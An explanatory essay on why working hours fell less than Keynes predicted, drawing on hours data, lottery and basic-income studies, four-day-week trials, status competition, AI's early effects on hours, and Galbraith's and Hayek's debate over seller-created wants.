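People can also take the gains from better machines as free time. If output per hour doubles and everyone works half as long for the same income, firms make as much as before and can still sell it. Keynes expected the rich countries to move a long way in this direction, as he explained in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He first gave it as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during the slump that became the Great Depression. He argued that the slump was hiding a much longer rise in prosperity.

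### What Keynes forecast

Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. That takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year. He thought technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1% a year and capital could grow by about 2%. He expected this to end, or nearly end, the struggle for subsistence, provided there were no major wars or major population growth.

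His forecast of leisure also depended on an assumption about what people want. Keynes called needs absolute if we feel them whatever other people have, and relative if we feel them only because meeting them puts us above others. A family needs a warm house whether or not its neighbours have one, but its wish for the biggest house in the street grows whenever a neighbour builds an extension. Keynes accepted that relative needs may have no limit. He expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on things other than making a living. His forecast depends on how much work goes into outdoing the neighbours, which he didn't estimate.

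Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week partly to prevent boredom. He thought people were so used to striving that most would be unhappy with nothing to do, so he wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible. He suggested that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would put off the problem for a long time. Fifteen hours was therefore not an estimate of how much work the economy would need, which might have been less.

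Keynes also expected some people to go on accumulating wealth for no purpose, always putting off consumption and never getting to it. Such a man, he wrote, doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and in truth only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Keynes hoped that everyone else would eventually stop admiring such people, but he thought society would need avarice for economic growth for at least another hundred years.

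### Two uses for the same productivity

Keynes's forecast of output has held up well. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) calculate that US labour productivity rose 5.6-fold between 1930 and the mid-2000s. Keynes had assumed no major wars and no large increase in population, but productivity rose this much despite the Second World War and a more than threefold rise in the world's population. The failure of his two conditions therefore does little to explain why working hours didn't fall as far as he predicted.

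But people can use a gain in productivity only once:

output per worker = output per hour × hours per worker

Suppose someone in 1930 worked 47 hours a week, about the norm in British industry. If output per hour rises 5.6-fold and the week shrinks to 15 hours, output per worker rises only 1.8-fold. For output per worker to rise four- to eightfold on a fifteen-hour week, output per hour would have to rise about 13- to 25-fold.

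Ramey and Francis read Keynes's forecast of a four- to eightfold increase as a forecast of productivity. On that reading he was right, but a fifteen-hour week would have left American workers producing less than twice as much as in 1930. If he meant the goods people could buy, which is closer to his wording, then reaching that increase with a fifteen-hour week would have required much faster technical progress than the United States has had.

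Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* how the world has divided its productivity gains between output and leisure. Between 1800 and 2025, output per hour rose about 24-fold, while hours per person fell by 38%. Output per person therefore rose about 15-fold, when it could have risen 24-fold if hours had not fallen. Andreescu and colleagues conclude that people took 35 to 40% of the gain as leisure.

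That share looks smaller when measured by growth rates. Productivity grew by about 1.4% a year and hours fell by about 0.2% a year, so hours fell by only about 0.15% for each 1% rise in productivity. If that relationship continued, cutting the week from 47 hours to 15 would take roughly a 2,000-fold rise in productivity. Andreescu and colleagues warn against applying the relationship mechanically, because they think hours fell largely through unions, laws and political pressure.

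### Hours per worker

The longest detailed series comes from the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, who covered 12 countries in western Europe and North America from 1870 to 2000. DataHub's *Working Hours*, which reproduces their figures, reports that annual hours per worker roughly halved over that time, to between 1,340 and 1,840. Working days became shorter, the two-day weekend spread, and workers gained paid leave and more public holidays. Huberman and Minns also compiled a weekly series, but it doesn't reflect longer holidays, and Our World in Data's *Weekly working hours* notes that it covers only full-time production workers outside agriculture.

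Andreescu and colleagues estimate that annual working hours worldwide fell by about a third, from 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025. The 1800 figure is more than 60 hours a week all year round. Most of the decline came between 1860 and 1980. European workers now average about 1,600 hours, equivalent to a 35-hour week with five weeks off.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put annual hours per worker in 2023 at about 1,340 in Germany (the lowest among its members), 1,800 in the United States and 2,200 in Mexico. Spread over 52 weeks, these come to about 26, 35 and 42 hours a week. A fifteen-hour week without holidays would be 780 hours a year, so even German workers average far more than that, and their average is low partly because many work part-time. Our World in Data cautions that national statisticians combine their sources in different ways, so small differences between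 countries mean little.

### Hours per adult and over a lifetime

Hours per worker fell in the United States, but the population did as much work as before because more people took jobs. Ramey and Francis combined censuses, labour surveys and time diaries to estimate how Americans spent an average week. Their figures for people aged 25 to 54 include those without jobs. Market work here means work that counts towards GDP, including unpaid work on a family farm.

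| Hours a week, ages 25–54 | 1900 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's market work | 49.4 | 36.8 |
| Women's market work | 7.9 | 26.1 |
| Men's housework and child care | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Women's housework and child care | 50.4 | 31.1 |
| Leisure, men and women together | 32.5 | 32.2 |

An average man and an average woman together did 111 hours of market work and housework a week in 1900, and the same in 2005. Men had shifted some of their working time from jobs to housework, and women had done the reverse. Leisure for this age group rose to 37 hours a week in 1980, but the whole gain had disappeared by 2005.

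Younger and older people's hours changed more. Americans aged 14 to 17 cut their market work from about 21 hours a week to 3, but their schooling and homework rose from 6 hours to 24. Ramey and Francis don't count schooling as leisure, though they suspect pupils dislike it less than earlier generations disliked their jobs. People over 65 gained the most leisure, going from 48 hours a week to 62. For everyone aged 14 and over, leisure rose from about 37 hours a week to 41, or 10% in a century.

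Over a lifetime the increase is much larger. An American born in 1890 who survived to 14 could expect about 96,000 hours of leisure from then on, and one born in 2000 can expect about 143,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from living longer, since leisure's share of the remaining lifetime rose only from 24% to 26%.

The figures for the early twentieth century are uncertain because few people kept time diaries. When Ramey and Francis chose assumptions that made early leisure as scarce as they thought possible, their estimate of it fell by three hours a week. The gain in weekly leisure over the century would then be about seven hours instead of four, still far less than Keynes expected.

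Estimates also depend on what counts as leisure. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that leisure for Americans aged 18 to 64 increased by four to nine hours a week between 1965 and 2003, depending on how they classified activities. Ramey and Francis found a somewhat smaller increase for the same group. They class most child care as housework, treat meals at work differently and take hours of work from another survey. In a 1985 survey they cite, Americans rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. They gave work 7, looking after a baby 7.2 and cleaning the house 4.9. By these ratings, a parent who replaces an hour of cleaning with an hour of looking after a baby enjoys the time more, even if neither hour counts as leisure.

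*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) covers 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. It finds that 59% of people aged 15 and over have a job and work an average of 43 hours a week, or about 25 hours per adult. People aged 20 to 59 work about as much in rich countries as in poor ones, and in the United States they average about 30 hours a week, the same as in 1900. Teenagers and older people work less in rich countries, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions and find that income makes no difference once these are accounted for.

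Economists disagree about how working hours vary between rich and poor countries. In *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018) found that adults work substantially more in poor countries than in rich ones, at all ages and levels of education. Gethin and Saez instead found the longest hours in middle-income countries such as India and Pakistan, though they describe the link between income and hours as weak. Two abstracts of their working paper differ on the shape of that link. Hours per adult follow a slight bell shape as income rises in the abstract for *Global Working Hours* (2025), but decline slightly in the abstract for a talk by Gethin.

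### Wrong in direction or only in speed

To fall from 47 hours to 15 in a century, the working week has to shrink by about 1.1% a year. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) reports slower declines. Hours per head of population in 25 countries fell by 0.46% a year between 1870 and 1998, and hours per person of working age in nine developed countries have fallen at almost the same rate since 1950.

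The table shows how long a 47-hour week in 1930 would be in 2026 at different rates of decline. Two of the rates are calculated from the totals in long series of hours per worker, Huberman and Minns's for the 12 countries and Andreescu and colleagues' for the world.

| Measure | Fall per year | Resulting week in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace needed for Keynes's forecast | 1.1% | 16 hours |
| Hours per worker, 12 rich countries, 1870–2000 | 0.5% | 29 hours |
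| Hours per person aged 15–64, nine developed countries, since 1950 | 0.45% | 30 hours |
| Hours per worker outside farming, United States, 1830–2015 | 0.3% | 35 hours |
| Hours per worker, world, 1800–2025 | 0.2% | 39 hours |
| Hours per person aged 15–64, United States, 1950–2013 | No clear trend | 47 hours |

If hours worked keep falling by 0.45% a year, the fifteen-hour week would arrive around 2180. It may arrive later, because the decline has slowed in some places. According to Boppart and Krusell, British hours fell until about 1980 and then levelled off.

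Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right qualitatively but "wildly off quantitatively". Gethin and Saez call the expectation that people will work less as the world grows richer "entirely wrong". The two pairs reach opposite conclusions partly because they emphasise different groups. Boppart and Krusell focus on people with jobs, whose hours have fallen in every developed country they examined. In their view, American hours per person held steady after the war only because many more women took jobs, which can't continue indefinitely. Gethin and Saez count everyone aged 20 to 59, so the rise in women's hours offsets the fall in men's.

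Keynes was writing about the length of shifts, so hours per worker are the fairer test of his fifteen-hour week. By that test, he was right that hours would fall, but in rich countries they have fallen less than half as fast as his prediction required. He also made the larger claim that people would have far more free time, which has not happened at all for Americans in the middle of life. Outside retirement, they have taken nearly all the gains from their higher productivity as goods and services. Figures on hours can't show whether they would have preferred more free time.

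### Hours since the arrival of AI chatbots

Generative AI could speed up the decline if workers kept the time it saved them. The best evidence so far comes from Denmark, where *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots can easily help with these occupations, which include software development, accounting and teaching. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

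They found no effect on hours or earnings by December 2024, and they could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. Two percent of a standard 37-hour Danish week is about 45 minutes. Most users saved some time, but 85% of them said they put it into other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.) Some also got new work from AI, such as checking its output or, for teachers, checking whether pupils had written their own homework.

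The time savings were also small, averaging 3% in an earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025). If Danish workers had taken all of that as leisure, their week would have shrunk by just over an hour, which is less than three years' progress at the pace Keynes's forecast required.

American time diaries point towards longer hours. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used a government survey in which people record everything they did the previous day. They ranked occupations by how much generative AI could affect their tasks, and compared 2022 with 2023. An occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week, and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure, than one a quarter of the way up. The extra work is more than 10% of the sample's average working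 week of about 35 hours.

Jiang and colleagues also studied the years 2004 to 2023, using AI patents to measure how exposed each occupation was to AI of all kinds. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they compared people within the same occupation over time. The lost leisure was mostly time spent on activities such as socialising, relaxing and travelling, while screen time hardly changed. When the pandemic moved many jobs home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs where employers could use AI to monitor staff.

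AI alone is unlikely to explain the 3.75-hour increase. The survey records people's jobs but not whether they used AI, and office work may have changed between 2022 and 2023 for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of organisations used generative AI in 2023. If a third of the workers accounted for the whole increase, they would each be working about 11 hours a week longer. The estimate of 1.15 hours is more believable, but it mostly reflects older kinds of AI and is still a correlation.

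The Danish study recorded who used chatbots, so it is stronger evidence about their effect. It could still miss changes that affected users and non-users alike, though Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of any. Neither study has data from after 2024, so they can't show how the more independent AI systems of 2026 are affecting working hours.

Recorded hours may also leave out some work. Researchers at the Haas business school in Berkeley, whom Counts interviewed, found that AI made it so easy to start a task that people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Some kept several AI agents running in the background while they did something else. Payroll records would miss most of this work, but a time diary could include it. This difference may explain part of the gap between the Danish and American results.

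## Do long hours show what people want?

People in rich countries could have taken much more of their productivity gains as free time. They may have preferred the goods, in which case long hours are a revealed preference, and an economy that keeps people busy making things is serving them. Or something may have kept them from the time they wanted, such as an employer who offers forty hours or nothing, or neighbours whose spending they felt they had to match. In that case, output has grown partly at the expense of time they would rather have had.

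### Income and substitution effects

A rise in hourly pay has two opposing effects on how much people work. It makes them richer, so they can afford more time off, which economists call the income effect. It also means they lose more pay for each hour they take off, which encourages them to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect.

Boppart and Krusell work through a standard case, which gives a simple formula for someone who lives on wages:

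hours = constant × wage^e, where e = (1 − s) ÷ (s + d)

Here, s measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises, and d measures how fast an extra hour of work becomes harder to bear. The exponent e is the elasticity of hours, roughly the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by 1%.

If the value of consumption is logarithmic, s is 1, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. When pay doubles, an hour's work earns twice as many dollars, each worth half as much, so the two effects cancel and hours stay the same. Hours fall only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar. In the table, the starting point is the 47-hour week of 1930, d is 2, and wages rise eightfold, the top of Keynes's range.

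| Value of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Elasticity of hours | Week after wages rise eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of what it was (logarithmic) | 0 | 47 hours |
| 35% | −0.15 | 34 hours |
| 25% | −0.25 | 28 hours |
| 4% | −0.55 | 15 hours |

An elasticity of −0.15 matches what Andreescu and colleagues estimated for the world since 1800. Boppart and Krusell cite an older comparison of 18 countries that found about −0.11. To reach a fifteen-hour week, people would have to be nearly satisfied by the time their consumption doubled, which is roughly what Keynes expected once they had met their absolute needs.

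Two replies to Keynes in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga, rest on this distinction. Econlib, an economics website, quotes both. Richard Freeman argues that Keynes underrated how strongly pay keeps even well-off people working, and that the two effects turned out to be in "more of a fair race". Gary Becker and Luis Rayo think Keynes was misled by the British gentlemen he knew, who lived on land and investments and so gave up little income by resting. Most people's wealth today is in their skills, which earn money only while they work.

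The formula alone can't settle the dispute, because some value of s will fit almost any history of hours. A better test is to give people money without changing their wage.

### What people do with money they didn't earn

Lotteries come close to that experiment. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues matched about 200,000 Swedish lottery players to official income records. They compared people who had the same chance of each prize, so luck alone decided who won more. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, and the drop lasted more than ten years. Someone who won $140,000 earned about 5.5% less than the average player, mostly by working fewer hours. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that, over a lifetime, a 20-year-old winner gives up at most 17 cents of after-tax earnings for each dollar of winnings, and a 60-year-old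 about 4 cents.

Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare lottery winners' earnings before and after the win, with later winners as a control group. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and consumed 60 cents more. Households in the top quarter by income cut their earnings more than twice as much per dollar won as those in the bottom quarter, who spent most of the money on consumption.

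A couple who earn $80,000 a year and start receiving another $40,000 a year would, at the American rate, cut their earnings by $20,000, which means working a quarter less if their hourly pay stayed the same. To go from forty hours a week each to fifteen, they would need about $100,000 a year in unearned income, or nearly $300,000 at the highest Swedish rate. These figures are rough because few winners receive that much and the Swedish estimate is after tax.

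The formula predicts that people earn 33 cents less for each unearned dollar they receive in the logarithmic case, and 50 cents less when the elasticity is −0.25. The American result therefore fits a future week of about 28 hours. The Swedish responses are too small for either case unless d is much higher than 2, which would mean that people dislike moving far from their usual hours in either direction.

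Lottery players may not be typical, and few of them are very poor. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reports that between 2017 and 2025, American charities and local governments ran at least 122 pilots that gave people a regular income. Thirty of these pilots chose recipients at random. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) analysed one of the largest trials, which paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

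Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their household income, excluding the payments, fell by about 28 cents for each dollar they received. They spent the freed time mainly on leisure, with no measurable increase in child care, exercise or job hunting. Recipients did better on several measures of well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

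Three years of payments are a weak test of what people would do with a lasting income. Recipients knew the money would stop, and near the end they looked harder for work. Smaller payments had less effect. Vivalt and colleagues report no significant change in employment in two other randomised programmes, which paid about $400 and $333 a month.

All of these people wanted some extra time when they could afford it. But most kept working, and they spent a large part of the money on goods and services.

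### The hours people say they want

People who receive unearned money still can't choose their hours if their employer sets them. In the American trial, hours fell mainly because people left their main job or stayed out of work, not because they shortened their week. At the start of the trial, 44% of participants with jobs said they would prefer different hours.

Since 1985, a large German household survey has asked people how many hours they would choose to work if their income changed to match. Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025), in *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, found that full-time workers in 2019 worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted to work 37.5. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours, and fewer than one in ten wanted more. In a British survey that ran from 1991 to 2008, 35 to 40% of full-time workers wanted fewer hours at the same hourly pay.

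In a survey of Americans that Jarosch and colleagues ran in 2024, more than 40% of full-time workers wanted longer hours and only slightly more than 20% wanted shorter ones. On average they wanted about three more hours a week.

The answers depend heavily on the question. In an official German survey, only about 5% of people say they would like to reduce their hours "with correspondingly lower earnings", and another 5% want more hours. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people take this question to be about plans they are actually making, whereas in the household survey they imagine having a free choice.

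Even with a free choice, Germans say they want a 37-hour week, not a 15-hour one. The hours they want have shown no clear trend since the mid-1980s, as the logarithmic case predicts. But people may adjust their wishes to the hours they see around them, so someone who has never met anyone who works 20 hours a week with full career prospects may not think to ask for it.

Job changes provide evidence that doesn't rely on surveys. *Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024) used payroll records from Washington State to see which employers attracted workers from others and what hours those employers offered. Workers had little say over their hours at a given firm. Their actual hours differed from their ideal by about 15% on average, and it would take a 12% pay rise to make up for the mismatch. But most wanted more hours, particularly in low-paid work such as shops and restaurants.

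Fixed schedules therefore keep people from the hours they want, but in the United States they seem to shorten the average week. Fixed schedules explain long hours better in some professions. George Akerlof showed in 1976 how a "rat race" can develop when employers can't observe commitment and treat long hours as a sign of it. Everyone then works longer to avoid looking lazy. Jarosch and colleagues cite a later study that found this pattern in law firms.

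A legal limit on hours could help such workers. Jarosch and colleagues measure welfare by what workers would pay to change their hours, and in their revised abstract they estimate that a 37-hour limit in Germany would be worth 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP to workers. Well-paid workers would gain most. But if output per hour didn't rise, the losses to shareholders and the tax system would outweigh the workers' gains at any limit below 43 hours.

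### Four-day-week trials

Trials of a shorter working week change the schedule for a whole workplace at once. The usual model is "100–80–100", which *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes as full performance in 80% of the hours for full pay.

The largest trial of a four-day week covered nearly 2,900 workers in six countries for six months. Allwork.Space's *This Four-Day Workweek Study Proves Less Hours Can Mean More Productivity* (2025) reports that 67% felt less burned out, 41% had better mental health and 38% slept better. The lead researcher, Wen Fan, told Scientific American that the team had wondered whether workers would rush to fit in the same work and feel worse, but the workers' stress fell.

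Two earlier trials had similar results. The review *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* summarises their designs. In Iceland, about 2,500 public and municipal workers went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36, and reported less stress and more time with their families than before. The comparison group had 354 people, and the review found no mention of adjustments for other differences between the groups. In Britain, 61 companies cut the week from 40 hours to 32 for six months in 2022. That trial compared workers only with their own earlier answers, and the number of respondents fell from 1,967 to 1,682.

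Companies that already liked the idea of a four-day week may also treat their staff better in other ways. Researchers in the six-country study acknowledged this limit, according to HealthDay. The trials also can't show how much pay people would give up for more time off, because nobody took a pay cut. Full pay for 80% of the hours is a 25% rise in hourly pay, all of it taken as time off. Workers might have been just as pleased to keep working five days for 25% more pay.

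The trials are more useful as evidence of wasted time. If a firm produces as much in 32 hours as in 40, its staff had been working an extra day a week without anyone getting more goods in return. In that case, the long hours came from habit or poor organisation.

### Taxes, unions and holidays

In the early 1970s, Germans and the French worked slightly more than Americans per person of working age. By the mid-1990s, they worked about a quarter to a third less. The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain most of the change. By his estimate, taxes, including those on spending, took about 59% of any extra pay a German or French worker earned, and about 40% of an American's. Taxes reduce the reward for an extra hour, while pensions and other benefits return much of the money to people whether they work or not, so they have less need to make up the lost income by working.

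If Prescott is right, high taxes explain Europe's short hours, and American hours are closer to what people choose when they keep more of their pay. The main objection is that his theory requires people to respond to taxes far more than studies of individual workers usually find. Scandinavians also work more than his theory predicts given their high taxes, perhaps because their governments spend some of the money on child care, which makes it easier to work.

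In a 2005 paper, Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed most of the gap between American and European working hours to unions and labour laws. They pointed to holidays, noting that the average American worked about 46 weeks a year and the average French worker 40. European unions had campaigned for shorter hours to share out jobs in declining industries. Once many people had long holidays, the time off became more enjoyable because friends and relatives were free too, a benefit that a worker bargaining alone can't get.

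This supports the idea that individual choices can leave people with less free time than they would choose together. But unions wanted shorter hours partly to save jobs, and Alesina and his co-authors found little sign that this worked. It is also hard to tell whether unions create a taste for leisure or are stronger where people already have one. The conflict over hours continues in Spain, where the government proposed to cut the standard week from 40 hours to 37.5 with no loss of pay. New Labor Forum reports that business opposition to the bill split the governing coalition.

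### New goods, status and unequal gains

Output per hour rose so much that Americans in the mid-2000s could have produced as much per worker as in 1930 by working about eight hours a week. Hardly anyone tried to live that way. One obvious reason is the arrival of new goods. Nobody in 1930 could buy antibiotics, a cheap flight or a mobile phone, and people may well have found these worth the extra work. (Whether sellers also created some of the wants is a separate question.) But new goods can also make free time more attractive. Mark Aguiar and colleagues attribute part of the decline in young American men's hours since 2004 to better computer games. Eight-hour-a-week jobs with proportional pay and health insurance are also hard to find, so the fact that few people work so little proves little about what they would choose.

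The British economist Fred Hirsch gave a more pessimistic explanation in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that growth can't satisfy what Keynes called relative needs, because not everyone can have a house in the best street. Hirsch called such goods positional. Robert Frank, an American economist, developed the argument with examples like school districts. Suppose 100 families bid for 50 houses near a good school. If every family works 50 hours a week instead of 40, they all bid more and the same 50 families get the houses. Each family had a good reason to work longer, but together they give up 1,000 hours a week and only raise the price of land.

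The best evidence that this affects the choice between goods and time is a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. About half of their respondents, who were mostly at Harvard, would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer would give up holiday time in order to have more of it than other people. If people compete over income more than over leisure, they will work longer than they would if everyone could agree to cut back. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park's 2005 finding that people in rich countries worked longer where incomes were more unequal also fits this explanation.

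Hypothetical choices by people at Harvard are thin evidence, however, and countries with high inequality often have weak unions, which may also lengthen hours. Keynes underestimated people's need for status, according to an April 2026 essay from BI Norwegian Business School, but the essay includes no data. Nobody has a good estimate of how many hours a week status competition adds. Status competition does affect how to read the lottery results, though. Winners move ahead of their neighbours and can relax, which wouldn't happen if everyone's income rose, so they may cut their hours more than a whole population would.

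In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), Robert and Edward Skidelsky blame long hours partly on unequal gains. Average productivity can rise fivefold while a cleaner still can't live on the pay from fifteen hours' work a week. The timing partly supports this explanation, since Americans in the middle of life lost leisure between 1980 and 2005, while inequality grew. It also fits the low-paid workers in Washington State who want more hours. But Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that less-educated Americans, whose pay grew least, gained the most leisure after 1965. Most well-paid professionals didn't cut their hours, even though they could afford to.

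### When wages are no longer the main income

In an AI-run economy, people might live mainly on dividends or public payments, like the gentlemen Becker and Rayo describe. The formula can be extended to include such income. In the table, someone working 47 hours a week could have eight times their old income either because their hourly pay has risen eightfold or because they also receive dividends worth seven times their full-time pay.

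| Source of the extra income | Hours if consumption has logarithmic value | Hours if its value falls faster (elasticity −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises eightfold | 47 | 28 |
| Pay stays the same and dividends are added | 17 | 7 |

When income rises through dividends rather than wages, people give up no more pay for an hour of rest than before, so no substitution effect keeps them at work. The same tastes that kept hours long in the twentieth century could then produce something close to Keynes's fifteen-hour week. If AI also pushed wages towards zero, people would give up almost no pay by resting, and long hours could no longer show that they preferred goods to free time.

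That depends on people receiving the dividends. If AI halved someone's wage and they had no other income, the formula with an elasticity of −0.25 predicts that they would work 56 hours instead of 47. People could then be short of both time and goods while the owners of the machines had plenty of both.

Status competition could also continue after people stop earning wages. Families living on equal dividends couldn't work longer hours to outbid each other for a house near a good school, but they could borrow, or save by cutting back on other things. The competition would take less of their time but could still influence much of their spending.

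Some people would keep working for reasons other than money. Most Swedish lottery winners kept their jobs, though few had won enough to retire on. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its only factory. The villagers had more free time than ever but borrowed fewer library books, and many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. They were also poor and had not chosen to stop work, so their experience is weak evidence about life on a comfortable dividend. It does suggest that people get a routine and company from a job that an income alone would not replace.

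## Wants that sellers create

Sellers had taught people to want some of the goods they worked long hours to buy. If production creates wants and then satisfies them, output could grow without making anyone better off, even though customers buy everything willingly. Consumer spending would not reveal the problem, because it shows only what people want by the time they buy. Perrier's version of the first welfare theorem excludes the problem by assumption.

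### Galbraith's dependence effect

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known version of this argument in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. His argument has three premises.

- People satisfy their most urgent wants first, so the more they have, the less another good should matter to them.
- In a rich country, production itself creates many of the remaining wants. Firms advertise, and people want what they see their neighbours enjoying.
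- If production creates a want, satisfying that want can't justify the production. Without the product, nobody would have missed it.

Galbraith concluded that in a rich country, rising output is weak evidence that people are better off. He imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding goods that calm the passion makes sense, unless the man bred the demons himself and each purchase stirs them up further. In that case, Galbraith wrote, he might ask whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". As Econlib points out, Galbraith accepted that even frivolous wants could be worth satisfying, but he objected to wants that didn't originate with the person who had them.

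Suppose a woman rates her life at 70 out of 100. Advertisements for silk shirts make her unhappy with her clothes, and her rating drops to 65. She buys a shirt for $40, and her rating returns to 70. Her purchase shows that she prefers having the shirt to going without it. GDP rises by $40, but she is no better off than before she saw the advertisements.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people living in isolation would not have most of their wants, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He argued that people learn from others to want nearly everything except food, shelter and sex. If learned wants didn't matter, literature and music wouldn't matter either, since nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any.

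A woman who discovers novels at school might go from 70 to 85 on the same scale. People who supply books created her want, and she is much better off for it. The same can be true of gadgets. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* quotes Jobs's remark that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them.

Hayek also argued that no single producer decides what people want. Every firm tries to influence its customers, but so do rival firms, parents, teachers and friends, and consumers still choose among everything on offer.

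Hayek was right that Galbraith's premises don't prove that satisfying a created want is worthless. But his objection doesn't refute a weaker version of Galbraith's claim. The woman with the shirt and the woman with the novel both paid willingly, so we can't tell from their purchases which of them gained. To find out, we would have to compare each woman's life now with her life before she had the want.

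A created want is suspect if the seller deceived the buyer, if buyers later regret giving in to it, or if the seller has made it painful to go without the product. Novels usually meet none of these conditions.

AI could make such wants more common. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants they had helped to create. Pueyo (2018) applies Galbraith's ideas in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* to an economy of AI-run firms in which the fastest-growing firms crowd out the rest. In his thought experiment, firms stimulate wants so effectively that people become addicted to both consumption and work, while wages fall to the minimum needed to survive. Pueyo assumes that neither governments nor technical limits hold the firms back, so his scenario is an extreme case rather than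 a forecast. Still, Hayek's point about rival influences would be weaker if people asked a single AI assistant what to read, eat and buy.

### When people choose more than they want

People can regret a choice even if nobody lied to them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who keeps eating may love crisps, or may hope the host will take them away. A host who looks only at how fast the crisps disappear will refill the bowl in both cases.

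In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app at all, and takes into account how long the visit is likely to last. The formulas use four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
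- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

On average:

items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the considered self wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user gets nothing from the feed and loses W on every item.

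Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 90%. The user wants to watch ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. The company then adjusts the feed to make it harder to stop watching.

| Chance that a video hooks the impulsive self | Videos watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 85% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

At 80%, the user watches 40% more videos than at the start but gets only a fifth of the benefit. At 85%, a visit would do more harm than good, so the user abruptly quits.

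The company could also have reached 14 videos by keeping people interested for longer. If p stayed at zero and q rose to about 93%, the user would watch 14 videos and gain 7 instead of 1. A company that measures only viewing time can't tell these two feeds apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to please its users, so the problem would remain even if it didn't care about profit.

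Some features that hook people also make the videos better. If v rose by 0.01 for every percentage point of p, users would be best off with p at about 68%, watching 12 videos. They would watch the most videos, about 24, with p at about 93%, but they would gain nothing.

In this model, the app leaves nobody worse off than if it didn't exist, because the considered self foresees staying longer than it wants to. Real people may underestimate how long they will stay, and so keep returning to an app that makes them worse off.

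### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can test whether people overuse a product by paying them to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among the 61% who wanted less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to leave and compared them with the rest.

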